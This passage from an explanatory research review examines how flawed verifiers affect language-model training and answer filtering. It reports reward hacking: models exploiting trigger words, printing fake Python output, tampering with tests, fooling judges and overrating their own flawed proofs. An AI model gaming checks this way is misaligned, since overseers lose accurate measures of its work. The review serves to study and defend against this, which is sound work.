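Egashira and colleagues tested these ideas by planting errors in an otherwise exact verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the researchers could track true accuracy and the verifier's error rates throughout training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. At each step, each model gave four answers to each of 64 new problems.

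Some of the planted errors were random, with the verifier wrongly accepting or rejecting a fixed share of answers. Others were systematic. One verifier rejected correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting, and another rejected those that lacked it. Others accepted near misses, or any answer that contained a particular word. The table shows what percentage of answers to 500 new problems were correct after training.

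| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting | 85.2 | 93.0 |
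| Rejects correct answers without the formatting | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic rejections mostly slowed learning, though OLMo lost 13.5 percentage points when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. But a model can learn to avoid a systematic rejection. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to write English that the verifier's language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic.

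Both models did far worse with a verifier that systematically accepted certain wrong answers than with an exact one. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so all the advantages were close to zero and the model had almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy plateaued but didn't fall, because a model that produces near misses is still doing roughly the right calculation.

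Rewarding the word "python" left the models much worse at the task than they were before training. They learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an arbitrary number presented as its output, rather than adding the word to an ordinary solution.

Suppose a group of four answers has two that use the trick and are wrong, and two honest attempts, one correct and one wrong. The verifier accepts all but the wrong honest attempt, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.58, and the rejected one has an advantage of −1.73. The two honest attempts therefore have an average advantage of −0.58, so training discourages doing the sum and encourages the trick.

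A verifier's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the result. Some verifiers with a very low initial false positive rate still caused a complete collapse. In another test, the researchers changed a verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value so that it accepted near misses on one side only. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided error steadily pushes the model towards answers that are too high or too low.

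### Why some errors cause a plateau and others a collapse

The words "Certainly" and "python" each guarantee a reward, but Qwen ended up with an accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what else the model does when it uses the word. A solution that opens with "Certainly" usually goes on to do the arithmetic properly.

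They measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. Let S be the set of a model's outputs that contain the trigger, before any training. Then

conditional advantage = the mean over S of the advantage that an exact verifier would give

A trigger's conditional advantage is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same problem, and negative if they tend to be worse. For instance, if exactly one of the four answers to each problem is correct, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. A trigger whose outputs are right 25% of the time then has a conditional advantage of zero. A value of 0.27 would mean that its outputs are right 37% of the time, and −0.13 would mean 19%.

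The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training. To vary both, the researchers took three-word phrases that OLMo used in 5% to 15% of its outputs, and trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Four of them illustrate the possible outcomes:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy | Outcome |
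|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% | Plateau |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% | Plateau |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% | Collapse |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% | Little effect |

"To the result" occurs naturally when a model describes an addition, so rewarding the phrase produced solutions full of correctly described additions. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions that accompany each problem, and the model learned to repeat those instructions over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as unpromising as "reason step by" but half as frequent, and the model dropped it and learned to do the sums. This fits the idea that a trick has to spread before honest attempts become reliable enough to compete with it.

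Models are less likely to exploit a trigger that works only some of the time. When "python" triggered a false acceptance 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse and then partly recovered. At 50%, neither model exploited it, and training went almost as well as with the exact verifier.

The same flaw can also be harmless for one generator and ruinous for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered the flaw and the verifier was in effect exact. But it collapsed under most of the verifiers that accepted near misses, while the other two models had only plateaued under them. The researchers think that it could already produce near misses before this training began, so rewarding them did little to improve it.

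The main pattern held with OLMo3-32B, with two other training algorithms, and in repeated runs. But the researchers planted simple errors in a simple task. A real verifier may have many flaws at once, some of which depend on the problem as well as the answer.

### Verifiers with flaws of their own

Many of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey trained models on verifiers whose errors nobody had planted. Several of these verifiers failed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs were a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted. Li, Wu and Liu trained a model ten times on mathematics problems with a judge that returned only yes or no. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded a small model's solutions using a process reward model, which scores solutions step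 by step, the small model's accuracy on Cobbe and colleagues' school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%.

Exact programs can be vulnerable too. Helff and colleagues trained a model to infer general rules from examples, with a program that checked only whether the model's output classified the examples correctly. The model learned to list the classifications without finding a rule. The program judged the classifications correctly but didn't test whether the output stated a general rule. After about 250 steps, reward kept rising while true performance stalled.

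The studies of random errors also mostly agree with the studies of planted errors. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. J doesn't fully determine the results in programming either. At a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors.

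Systematic false acceptances don't always grow, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The flawed tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20. The rate of false acceptances didn't increase over 800 training steps, possibly because each set of tests had its own gaps, so no single habit could earn false acceptances across many problems. In the arithmetic task, by contrast, "Certainly" and "python" worked on every problem.

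An error that the model can't exploit may still do harm. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy fell further as they replaced more, from a 1.5-point drop at 10% to a 9.8-point drop at 100%. The verifier was rewarding mistakes that the model already tended to make, so the errors weren't random noise. The model wasn't searching for blind spots either, since the wrong references were fixed in advance.

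Some models never find an available flaw. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models in a programming environment that allowed them to tamper with the tests, and only two learned to do so, though all eight had the same incentive. In a further experiment, they first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which involved tampering. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Besides having an incentive, the generator must therefore produce the exploit often enough for training to reinforce it, as in the arithmetic experiments.

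These exceptions show that search alone does not determine whether a verifier becomes less accurate. A generator trained against a verifier threatens its accuracy when the generator can reach a flaw and exploiting that flaw is rewarded often enough to outpace real improvement. Whether the generator can reach a flaw depends on what it already tends to produce, so two generators trained in the same way against the same verifier can end up behaving very differently.

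The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most concerned mathematics. Qwen models can improve even when the reward carries no information, so improvement in one is weak evidence that its verifier was sound. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on one benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the benchmark's problems were in Qwen's earlier training data.

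Short training runs can make a verifier look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues planted eight biases in judges that graded answers against written criteria. Models exploited six of them, but the first only after 68 training steps and the last after 478, and never exploited the other two. They tended to take longer to exploit biases less related to the task.

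## Do stronger generators make verification harder or easier?

The studies of model verifiers described above found that verifiers catch fewer of the wrong answers that stronger generators write. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to point the other way. It tested programs written by language models of very different ability and found that, among programs that passed a limited set of tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. The first result might be a reason to pair a verifier with a weak generator, while the second is a reason to avoid doing so.

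The first finding concerns the TNR, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects. The second concerns precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. The two findings are compatible because the TNR can fall while precision rises as a generator improves.

### Programs that pass limited tests

Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. Other researchers had added many more tests to create extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests as the standard for correctness.

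The researchers drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. For Command Light, a weak model whose programs seldom passed, they drew 1,000 per task on HumanEval+. They left out tasks where some program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. On the remaining tasks the verifier never rejected a correct program (a true positive rate, or TPR, of 1), so all its mistakes were false acceptances.

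One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that did this but also truncated every number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The program passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Incorrect programs that passed the tests like this also broke requested rules on naming, line length and comments more often than correct programs did, so a style check would have given some evidence of correctness.

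Resampling can't raise a weak model's accuracy above the verifier's precision, so the weak model can never match a strong one whose single-attempt accuracy is higher than that. Many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason. The main estimates may even be too favorable to the weaker models, because they exclude tasks on which none of a model's programs passed. Command Light had no passing program on a substantial share of HumanEval+ tasks, even after 1,000 draws per task, and those tasks were probably among its hardest.

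### Precision and TNR can move in opposite directions

The starkest figures from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B's TNRs of 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for Qwen3-32B, give an example. Suppose that the weaker generator is right 30% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and that the verifier accepts 90% and 97% of their correct solutions respectively. These four figures are assumptions, chosen to fit the general pattern. Out of 1,000 solutions from each generator:

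| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 300 | 900 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 270 | 873 |
| Wrong solutions | 700 | 100 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 224 | 83 |
| Precision | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Verifier gain | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The verifier removes 476 wrong solutions from the weak generator's output and only 17 from the strong generator's. Yet the strong generator's accepted solutions contain far fewer errors, because it produced few wrong solutions.

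The base rate and the verifier's rates both differ between the columns, but we can change them one at a time. If we raise the base rate from 0.3 to 0.9 and keep the TPR at 0.90 and the TNR at 0.68, precision is 0.96 and the gain is 0.06. The lower TNR in the second column then reduces precision to 0.91, raising the share of errors among accepted solutions from 3.8% to 8.7%. If we instead change the verifier's rates first and keep the base rate at 0.3, the gain falls to 0.03. Either change alone removes most of the gain, so how much of the loss we attribute to subtler errors depends on which change we make first.

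### Does the coding result go beyond base rates?

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and therefore write fragile programs that pass only because the tests are incomplete. But weaker models would have lower precision even if every model's wrong programs passed equally often, because they write fewer correct ones. To find out whether fragility also lowers precision, we need to compare the models' false positive rates (FPR), the share of each model's wrong programs that pass.

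In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used the same programs to calculate the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and found that it rises as models get stronger, contrary to the speculation. On HumanEval+, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this share was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP+. Iyengar calls this share the "false positive rate" and presents the finding as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' 2024 result, but they use the term for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger.

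So the coding data agree with the studies of model verifiers after all. They also suggest that the 2024 trend is smaller than base rates alone would produce. Suppose Vicuna-7B writes a correct program 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% of the time, and treat each benchmark-wide FPR as if it applied to a single task:

| FPR of the tests | Precision, weak model | Precision, strong model |
|---|---|---|
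| 1.5% for both | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| 31% for both | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 1.5% and 31%, as measured | 0.88 | 0.95 |

With the same false positive rate for both models, the gap in precision is 0.12 or 0.68, depending on which rate is used. With the measured rates, it is 0.07. The stronger model's errors pass the verifier more easily, which reduces but does not eliminate the precision advantage it gets from its higher base rate of correct answers.

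This doesn't establish that GPT-4o's errors are subtler than Vicuna's on the same task. A model's FPR depends only on the tasks it sometimes gets wrong, and for a strong model those may mostly be the tasks with the poorest tests. The original tests were often poor, with a precision below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks that Stroebl and colleagues analysed. Comparing the models only on tasks that all of them had failed at least once, as Zhou and colleagues did for mathematics, would distinguish between the two explanations.

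Iyengar tested verifiers that return a score, comparing how 19 reward models scored wrong answers by two Llama models on 500 mathematics problems. At a fixed cut-off, 16 of the 19 reward models passed the 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers more often than the 8-billion-parameter model's. When Iyengar set a separate cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about the number expected by chance. The reward models had given the stronger generator's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong, but were no worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

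A similar effect could explain part of the fall in TNR for verifiers that answer only yes or no. Suppose each verdict depends on a hidden score, normally distributed with the same spread for correct and wrong solutions. A TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.68 then put the average correct solution 1.75 standard deviations above the average wrong one. If the TNR fell to 0.17 only because the verifier became more lenient, the TPR would rise to 0.997. If the TPR were 0.97, as assumed above, the separation would have shrunk to 0.93 standard deviations, about half. Zhou and colleagues report that TPR approaches 1 for the strongest generators. At that level, a difference of two or three percentage points in TPR determines whether the verifier has become more lenient or worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In both cases, the wrong solutions get through if the user can't adjust the verifier's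 leniency.

### Where filtering helps most

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much a verifier improves a generator's output. For each problem, they took a generator's 64 solutions, kept those that GPT-4o accepted, and calculated the share of these that were correct. If GPT-4o rejected all 64, they used the generator's unfiltered accuracy. The main comparison used 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, which the 15 generators solved 70% to 80% of the time on average.

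Filtering helped weak to medium-strength generators most. It narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, a reduction of about three quarters. That pair is a favourable example, because over the full collections of problems, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model.

Zhou and colleagues explain the peak by the verifier's rates: weak to medium generators make errors that GPT-4o catches, and GPT-4o still accepts most of their correct solutions. But a peak would appear even if the rates never changed, because the gain, p(1 − p)·J/A, is zero for a generator that is never right and for one that is always right. (A is the share of candidates that the verifier accepts.) Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, prove an equivalent result for drawing until the verifier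 accepts. Setting the derivative of the gain to zero gives the base rate at which the verifier helps most:

best base rate = √FPR / (√TPR + √FPR)

If a verifier is better than guessing and has the same TPR and FPR for every generator, filtering raises accuracy most when the generator's own accuracy is below one half. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.32, the largest gain is 0.25, at a generator accuracy of 0.37. A finding that filtering helps weaker generators most is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that stronger generators make subtler errors. Direct measurements of TNR are much better evidence.

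The near tie between the two Gemma models doesn't contradict the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found either. A weak generator with a verifier beats one attempt by a strong generator only if

precision on the weak generator's candidates > base rate of the strong generator

In the worked example, the precision is 0.55, which is better than the accuracy of a generator that is right half the time but far below that of one that is right 90% of the time. The two generators in Zhou and colleagues' comparison were only 10 points apart before GPT-4o filtered their outputs.

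### Later attempts and harder problems

Precision also depends on how many candidates the user is willing to draw. Stroebl and colleagues took 200 programs per task from each of four Llama and Code Llama models and simulated submitting the first one that passed the verifier, with a limit on the number of attempts. A correct submission earned one point, a wrong one lost a set number of points, and a task with no passing program scored zero. They averaged the scores over 1,000 random orderings of the programs. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even when computation was treated as free.

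More attempts hurt because the later ones go mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. Easy tasks tend to produce a passing program straight away and leave the pool. On any given task, the draws are independent, so the tenth program is still as likely to be correct as the first.

The researchers built a small model of this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves them 87% of the time. It solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On an easy task it accepts 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.25, or about 90%, of programs, and 96% of those are correct. On a hard task it accepts 35%, of which 37% are correct. Working through the attempts in order gives:

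| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | Correct programs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% |

If a wrong program does C times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while the share in the last column is above C/(1 + C). With C = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the user should stop after two attempts. With C = 2 it is 67%, so the user should stop after one. With C = 10 it is 91%, and the user should not make any. If C is below about 0.6, another attempt is always worthwhile, because the share never falls below 37%.

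Precision falls faster for some models than for others as the number of attempts grows. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts. It rose slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limit on attempts was much higher for them when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer to one problem. The user draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random, and having none to submit counts as a failure. If the draws are independent,

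success = precision × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. It tends to 1 as N grows, so the success rate approaches the verifier's precision. With a single candidate, the formula reduces to p·TPR, so the verifier can lower the success rate but cannot raise it. Iyengar observed this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for testing AI systems that write code. With one attempt per problem, keeping only the solutions that a language model accepted cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

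The formula has a companion for small budgets. A verifier with the same TPR and no false positives would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p·TPR)^N. False positives can spoil the result only if the N draws include a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance on one draw:

0 ≤ 1 − (1 − p·TPR)^N − success ≤ N(1 − p)·FPR

Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time and the verifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1.5%. With 10 draws, the success rate is 62%, compared with 65% if there were no false positives. With 100 draws, it is 88%, compared with almost 100%, so false positives cause nearly all the remaining failures.

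The success rate over a set of problems is the average of this formula across the problems, which can differ greatly from the formula applied to average rates. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the mathematics problems in one of Iyengar's datasets 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Each further attempt at those problems gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer.

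*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that when the generator is weak, even a verifier with a low false positive rate (FPR) can accept wrong answers to many problems. The paper compares ways of dividing a budget of attempts among problems, using stored samples from models that solved only 1% to 9% of attempts on average. In the simulations, a problem closed as soon as the verifier accepted an answer. With a budget of 16 attempts per problem and an FPR of 5%, most of the hopeless problems closed with a wrong answer, because the chance of accepting at least one of 16 wrong answers is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The advantage of the best methods over taking the problems in turn fell by about 40% at an FPR of 2% and almost vanished at 5%.

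The precision formula explains why. If a generator is right 2% of the time, even a verifier with a TPR of 1 needs an FPR of about 2% or less for half of the accepted answers to be right. If a generator is right 90% of the time, 90% of the accepted answers are right even when the verifier accepts everything. A weak generator therefore needs a much more accurate verifier to reach the same precision, although its individual errors are easier to catch.

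### Wrong answer keys

The falling TNR could also reflect wrong answer keys, and their effect grows with the generator's strength. Suppose a share e of the keys are wrong, regardless of how hard the problems are, and no candidate happens to match a wrong key. A generator that is truly right with probability c then has a share 1 − (1 − e)c of its answers marked wrong. A perfect verifier rejects only the truly wrong ones, so

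measured TNR = (1 − c) / (1 − (1 − e)c)

If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect verifier appears to have a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.99 on a generator that is right 40% of the time, but only 0.51 on one that is right 98% of the time. The stronger generator makes so few real errors that about half of its answers marked wrong are actually correct.

Faulty references can be far more common than 2% on hard problems. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but even if the other 362 problems are sound, about 16% of the 500 have flawed tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution,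 a perfect verifier would have a measured TNR of 0.90 on a generator that is right 40% of the time and 0.40 on one that is right 90% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues rechecked answers marked wrong against the same keys, so the recheck couldn't correct a bad key. Their choice to compare TNRs only on problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once gave more protection, because every generator then faced the same bad keys. If each problem counts equally in the average, a perfect verifier's measured TNR can't fall below one minus the share of compared problems with bad keys. That share may be higher than in the full collection, because a bad key nearly always causes every generator to be marked wrong at least once. If 2% of the 2,347 mathematics problems had bad keys and only a fifth of all the problems qualified, about 10% of the compared problems would have bad keys. A verifier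 with a real TNR of 0.68 and a TPR of 0.95 would still have a measured TNR of at least 0.62, far above 0.17.

The coding data offer less protection. An extended test that fails a correct program is the counterpart of a bad key, because it makes the original tests appear to have accepted an incorrect program. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests, from every model, failed the extended ones. They traced most of these cases to a fault in how the extended tests compared large numbers, and removed the tasks. That rule misses faulty tests that fail only some of these programs. Many tasks also don't specify how to handle unusual inputs. On one of them, some programs failed because they reported an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues expected such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models similarly,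 but they didn't test this. Even if it caused the same share of each model's correct programs to fail, it would raise a strong model's FPR more, because a strong model has more correct programs to misclassify and fewer real errors to dilute them. Part of GPT-4o's 31% could therefore come from the extended tests.

Wrong answer keys may still contribute to the fall in TNR, but confirming this would require correcting the keys and recounting the verifiers' errors. They can't explain every result, because Pandit and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when human experts did the marking instead of an answer key.

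## Can a better verifier or a more cooperative generator remove the dependence?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a stronger verifier catches the errors that a weaker one misses in strong generators' solutions. They compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers of mathematics solutions. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as generators got stronger, because both verifiers missed more of the wrong solutions. On strong generators' solutions, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 0.1.

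A ceiling on the possible gain could produce the same pattern, because even a perfect verifier can add only 0.1 when a generator is already right 90% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty separately for each generator, so their comparison also covers problems on which a strong generator often fails. On a problem that the generator solves half the time, a perfect verifier would add 0.5. A gain of 0.1 there means a precision of 0.6, so a verifier that accepts 97% of correct solutions must also accept about 65% of wrong ones.

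### What stronger verifiers have achieved

Across all problems, the models that solved more problems were also more accurate verifiers. But on hard problems, which the 15 generators solved 10% to 30% of the time on average, better solvers were hardly better verifiers, and balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 0.65. Those generators are now old. A newer model may find the same problems easy and verify their solutions well, in which case accuracy would level off on harder problems instead.

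Longer reasoning didn't remove the effect in Zhou and colleagues' follow-up tests, as described earlier. Tools can make a verifier much more accurate. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check solutions in two directions. In the forward pass, the model checks whether each step follows from the ones before it. In the backward pass, it starts from the answer and checks whether that answer meets the conditions in the problem. The model can run Python code in both passes to check calculations.

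The researchers had several verifiers choose the best of 128 solutions to each problem:

| Verifier | 500 mathematics problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with 70 billion parameters | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning without tools | 72.4% | 36.7% |
| Trained two-way verifier, also built on Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 53.3% |

On AIME 2024, the trained verifier's lead over plain Qwen3-4B comes from only five problems. The trained verifier also used 8,349 tokens per check, compared with 2,560 for plain Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues gave every verifier the same fixed set of candidates, which makes the ranking fair but doesn't show how much of the lead would remain with a stronger generator.

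Evidence from training is more direct, because the generator changes while the verifier stays the same. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions, using a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, so a better verifier reduced the dependence on the generator. Yet judges that compared answers without the list still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria reliably, but the criteria didn't cover everything that made an answer good.

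Y. Liu and colleagues trained models against judges with and without written reasoning, and used a separate "gold" judge to measure true quality. The models learned to exploit the judges without reasoning, whatever their size. Models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the gold judge, so an evaluator who relied on it would have thought the training had succeeded. These models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

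### Repairing the mistakes that a search has found

Developers can look for a verifier's mistakes and train it not to repeat them, instead of replacing it. Li, Wu and Liu did this with the yes-or-no judge that had caused half of their training runs to collapse. They searched for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject answers containing those strings. Gupta and Joshi report that the mean number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and that none of the eight collapses seen across two datasets recurred with the fine-tuned judges. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the drop in the mean.

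A fresh search against the hardened judges still found strings that made them accept wrong answers 8.75% to 31% of the time. This is an improvement, since similar searches against ordinary judges had pushed that rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. But the hardening covered the strings found in the first search and only partly protected the judges against others.

A simple model shows why repeated repairs bring diminishing returns. Suppose a judge has 10 flaws that any one search finds with probability 0.5 and 100 flaws that it finds with probability 0.01, and that the developer repairs every flaw found. Then

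expected flaws found in round t = 10 × 0.5 × 0.5^(t−1) + 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1)

The first search finds 6 flaws on average and the sixth finds 1.1. About 95 of the judge's 110 flaws remain at that point, although the judge looks far safer. Halving the number remaining would take about 69 more rounds of the same search. A generator that differs from the search procedure may still hit those flaws often. Hardening therefore reduces the dependence only for generators that resemble the search.

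Some repairs remove a whole class of errors. Helff and colleagues' model had learned to list classifications instead of finding a rule. After they added a check for this shortcut, the gap between reward and true performance stayed near zero. Such a check works on every answer that takes the shortcut, including ones nobody has seen, but the developer has to know about the shortcut first.

Supplying correct verdicts from time to time during training helps only partly. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed verifier and an exact one. When they used the exact one every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. They had to use it every two steps to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

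### Improving the verifier along with the generator

A verifier trained once on old outputs can become less accurate as the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Cui and colleagues in which this happened to a fixed process reward model as training changed the generator. A natural response is to keep retraining the verifier on the generator's current outputs.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample, with 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score, rewarding it more the closer its prediction was to the expert's score.

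Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right low score gets full marks even if the faults it lists don't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs were no less accurate.

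Next they trained a proof generator, using the verifier's scores as the reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the generator tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So the researchers rewarded honest self-assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy and quality of the self-assessment)

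A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if the generator identifies the flaws, and 0 if it rates the proof as complete. The generator's best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before finishing.

As the generator improved, it wrote proofs whose errors the verifier often missed on a single reading. Those proofs were the most useful training examples for the verifier, but also the slowest for experts to mark. The researchers automated the marking in four steps:

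1. The verifier analyses each proof many times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier examines every analysis that reports a fault, again several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof receives that score. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, it receives a 1.
4. The remaining proofs go to human experts or are thrown away.

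In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and spot checks agreed well with experts' judgments.

Repeated analysis works because a verifier that usually misses an error may still catch it sometimes. If one reading finds the error with probability q, then at least one of n independent readings finds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.05, going from one reading to 64 raises that probability from 5% to 96%. Training on the resulting labels improves the verifier's ability to catch, in a single reading, errors that used to take many.

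If q is zero, however, the procedure labels the flawed proof as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of error. The risk is greater because each generator starts as a copy of the current verifier, and models are more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes. Retraining this way reduces the dependence for errors that the verifier can sometimes detect, but for errors it never detects, any improvement depends on whether the labels are correct.

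Labels based on a model's agreement with itself can be wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a model trained on its own majority answers, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random. Shao and colleagues' procedure is more cautious than a majority vote, since a few confirmed faults can outweigh many favourable readings.

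For each contest problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then repeatedly rewrote the best proofs to address the faults found. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

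This procedure searches hard for proofs that the verifier rates highly, which could turn up persuasive but wrong ones. Even so, the fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and where the system failed, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. This is good evidence that the final verifier worked on this generator's outputs, but it comes from only 24 problems and doesn't show how the verifier would do on another generator's proofs.

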